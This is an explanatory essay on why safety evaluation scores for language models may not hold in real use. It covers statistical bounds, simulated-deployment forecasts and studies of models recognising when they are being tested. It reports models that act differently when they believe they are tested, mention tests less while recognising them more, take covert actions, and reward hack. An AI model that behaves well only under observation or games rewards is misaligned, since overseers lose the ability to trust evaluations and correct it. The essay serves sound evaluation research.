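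Whether a margin is small depends on the behaviour. A margin of 1 percentage point is strict for a mathematics score, but for dangerous advice it would allow 10,000 additional failures in a million uses.

### From test prompts to real ones

All these error bars describe prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Let T be the distribution of test prompts and R the distribution of real ones, and let f(x) be the model's average score on prompt x, between 0 and 1. The average score in the tests minus the average in use is

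Σ (T(x) − R(x)) × f(x)

The average test score exceeds the average score in use by the most when f is 1 on every prompt that is more common in the tests than in use and 0 on all others. The difference then equals the TV between T and R, so the average score in use is at least the test score minus the TV.

A classifier can show that the TV is large. If a draw is equally likely to come from either distribution, the best possible classifier identifies its source with probability 1/2 + TV/2, so a classifier with accuracy a shows that the TV is at least 2a − 1. If a = 0.8, the TV is at least 0.6, and the score guaranteed in use is at most 0.99 − 0.6 = 0.39 when the test score is 0.99. A more accurate classifier could lower this guarantee further. A poor classifier can't raise it, because low accuracy doesn't show that the TV is small.

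The score falls to 0.39 only in the worst case, where the model fails on everything peculiar to real use and passes almost everything else. Suppose that 80% of test prompts are about mathematics and 20% about law, and that in use the shares are reversed. A classifier that uses only the topic is right 80% of the time, and the TV is again 0.6. If the model scores 1 on mathematics and 0.95 on law, its average is 0.99 in the tests and 0.96 in use. An evaluator who knows the topic shares can calculate the average in use by reweighting the test scores, as long as the prompts within each topic are alike. The classifier might also rely on something that doesn't affect the model's answers, such as punctuation.

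The bound is nearly useless for rare failures. If 3,000 tests without a failure limit the failure rate to 0.1%, a total variation distance of 0.01 between testing and use raises the limit in use to 1.1%.

Evaluators can reduce the gap between tests and use by testing on real prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in each of 20 categories after release.

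The forecasts for three GPT-5-series models were mostly within a factor of two to five of the later rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, even though the prompts came from an earlier model's users.

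Overall, the method's forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. But they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Can models tell tests from real use?

The model under test can itself be the classifier that tells tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, to 12 models. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript and scored the transcript by the share of answers that indicated a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family did best. The study built on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, who, according to Li and colleagues, found AUROCs of up to 0.83 across nine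 models.

An AUROC isn't an accuracy, so 2a − 1 doesn't apply. But the bound from the dispute over machine text, AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, can be rearranged as

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

Ignoring sampling error, an AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two sets of transcripts. If test prompts and prompts in use differed by that much, the most that a test score of 0.99 could guarantee is a score of at least 0.46 in use.

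The prompts may differ by less than the full transcripts do, because the transcripts also contain models' replies. Li and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for about 11% of the variation in real-use transcripts' scores, and every judge rated Claude's transcripts as most like real use. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

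### Noticing a test without being asked

A model that can sort transcripts when asked may never consider the question while it works. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. This limit assumes that the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

Researchers usually measure spontaneous recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found such remarks in 7% to 23% of answers from three reasoning models, depending on the model and the prompts. This method gives only a lower limit on the rate of recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

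Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open-weight models' written outputs with their internal activations. At most 6.1% of any model's outputs showed even weak signs of recognising a test. At the best layer of each model, a simple classifier reading the activations separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts, with a rank correlation below 0.19. Benchmark questions and ordinary chats also differ in topic and style, so the classifier's success doesn't prove that the models recognised a test.

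Successive models can mention being tested less often even as they get better at recognizing tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of interactions in which the model brought up being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

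### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognition distorts a test only if the model then acts differently. Suppose a model never fails when it believes it is in a test and fails 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real prompts for tests, its failure rate is 0.4% in the tests and 1.8% in use. In general, if nothing else differs between the prompts,

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (h − m) × (u − v)

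Here h is the share of test prompts that the model takes for tests, and m is the share of real prompts that it takes for tests. The model's failure rate is u when it takes a prompt for real and v when it takes it for a test. The difference h − m can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of test and real prompts, but u − v can be zero even for a model that recognises every test.

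The rule of three also gives a weaker bound when a model can recognize tests. If the model in the example passes 3,000 tests, only about 600 of them show how it behaves when it believes a prompt is real. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate for prompts it believes are real is then 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments that added or removed reasoning about tests. In one, this changed how often models took covert actions, while in another, on open-weight models, it had at most small effects on the answers. Changing the models' internal activations instead had effects that varied in size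 and direction from model to model.

This uncertainty can affect safety claims. OpenAI trained a version of its o3 model to reason about a written policy against scheming, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company cautioned that the model had also become better at recognising tests, which may have confounded the result. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

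Evaluators can bring h closer to m by making tests resemble real use, though they can't easily control how a model acts on its beliefs. Williams and colleagues report that models suspected they were being tested about as often in the team's simulated conversations as in real ones, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.
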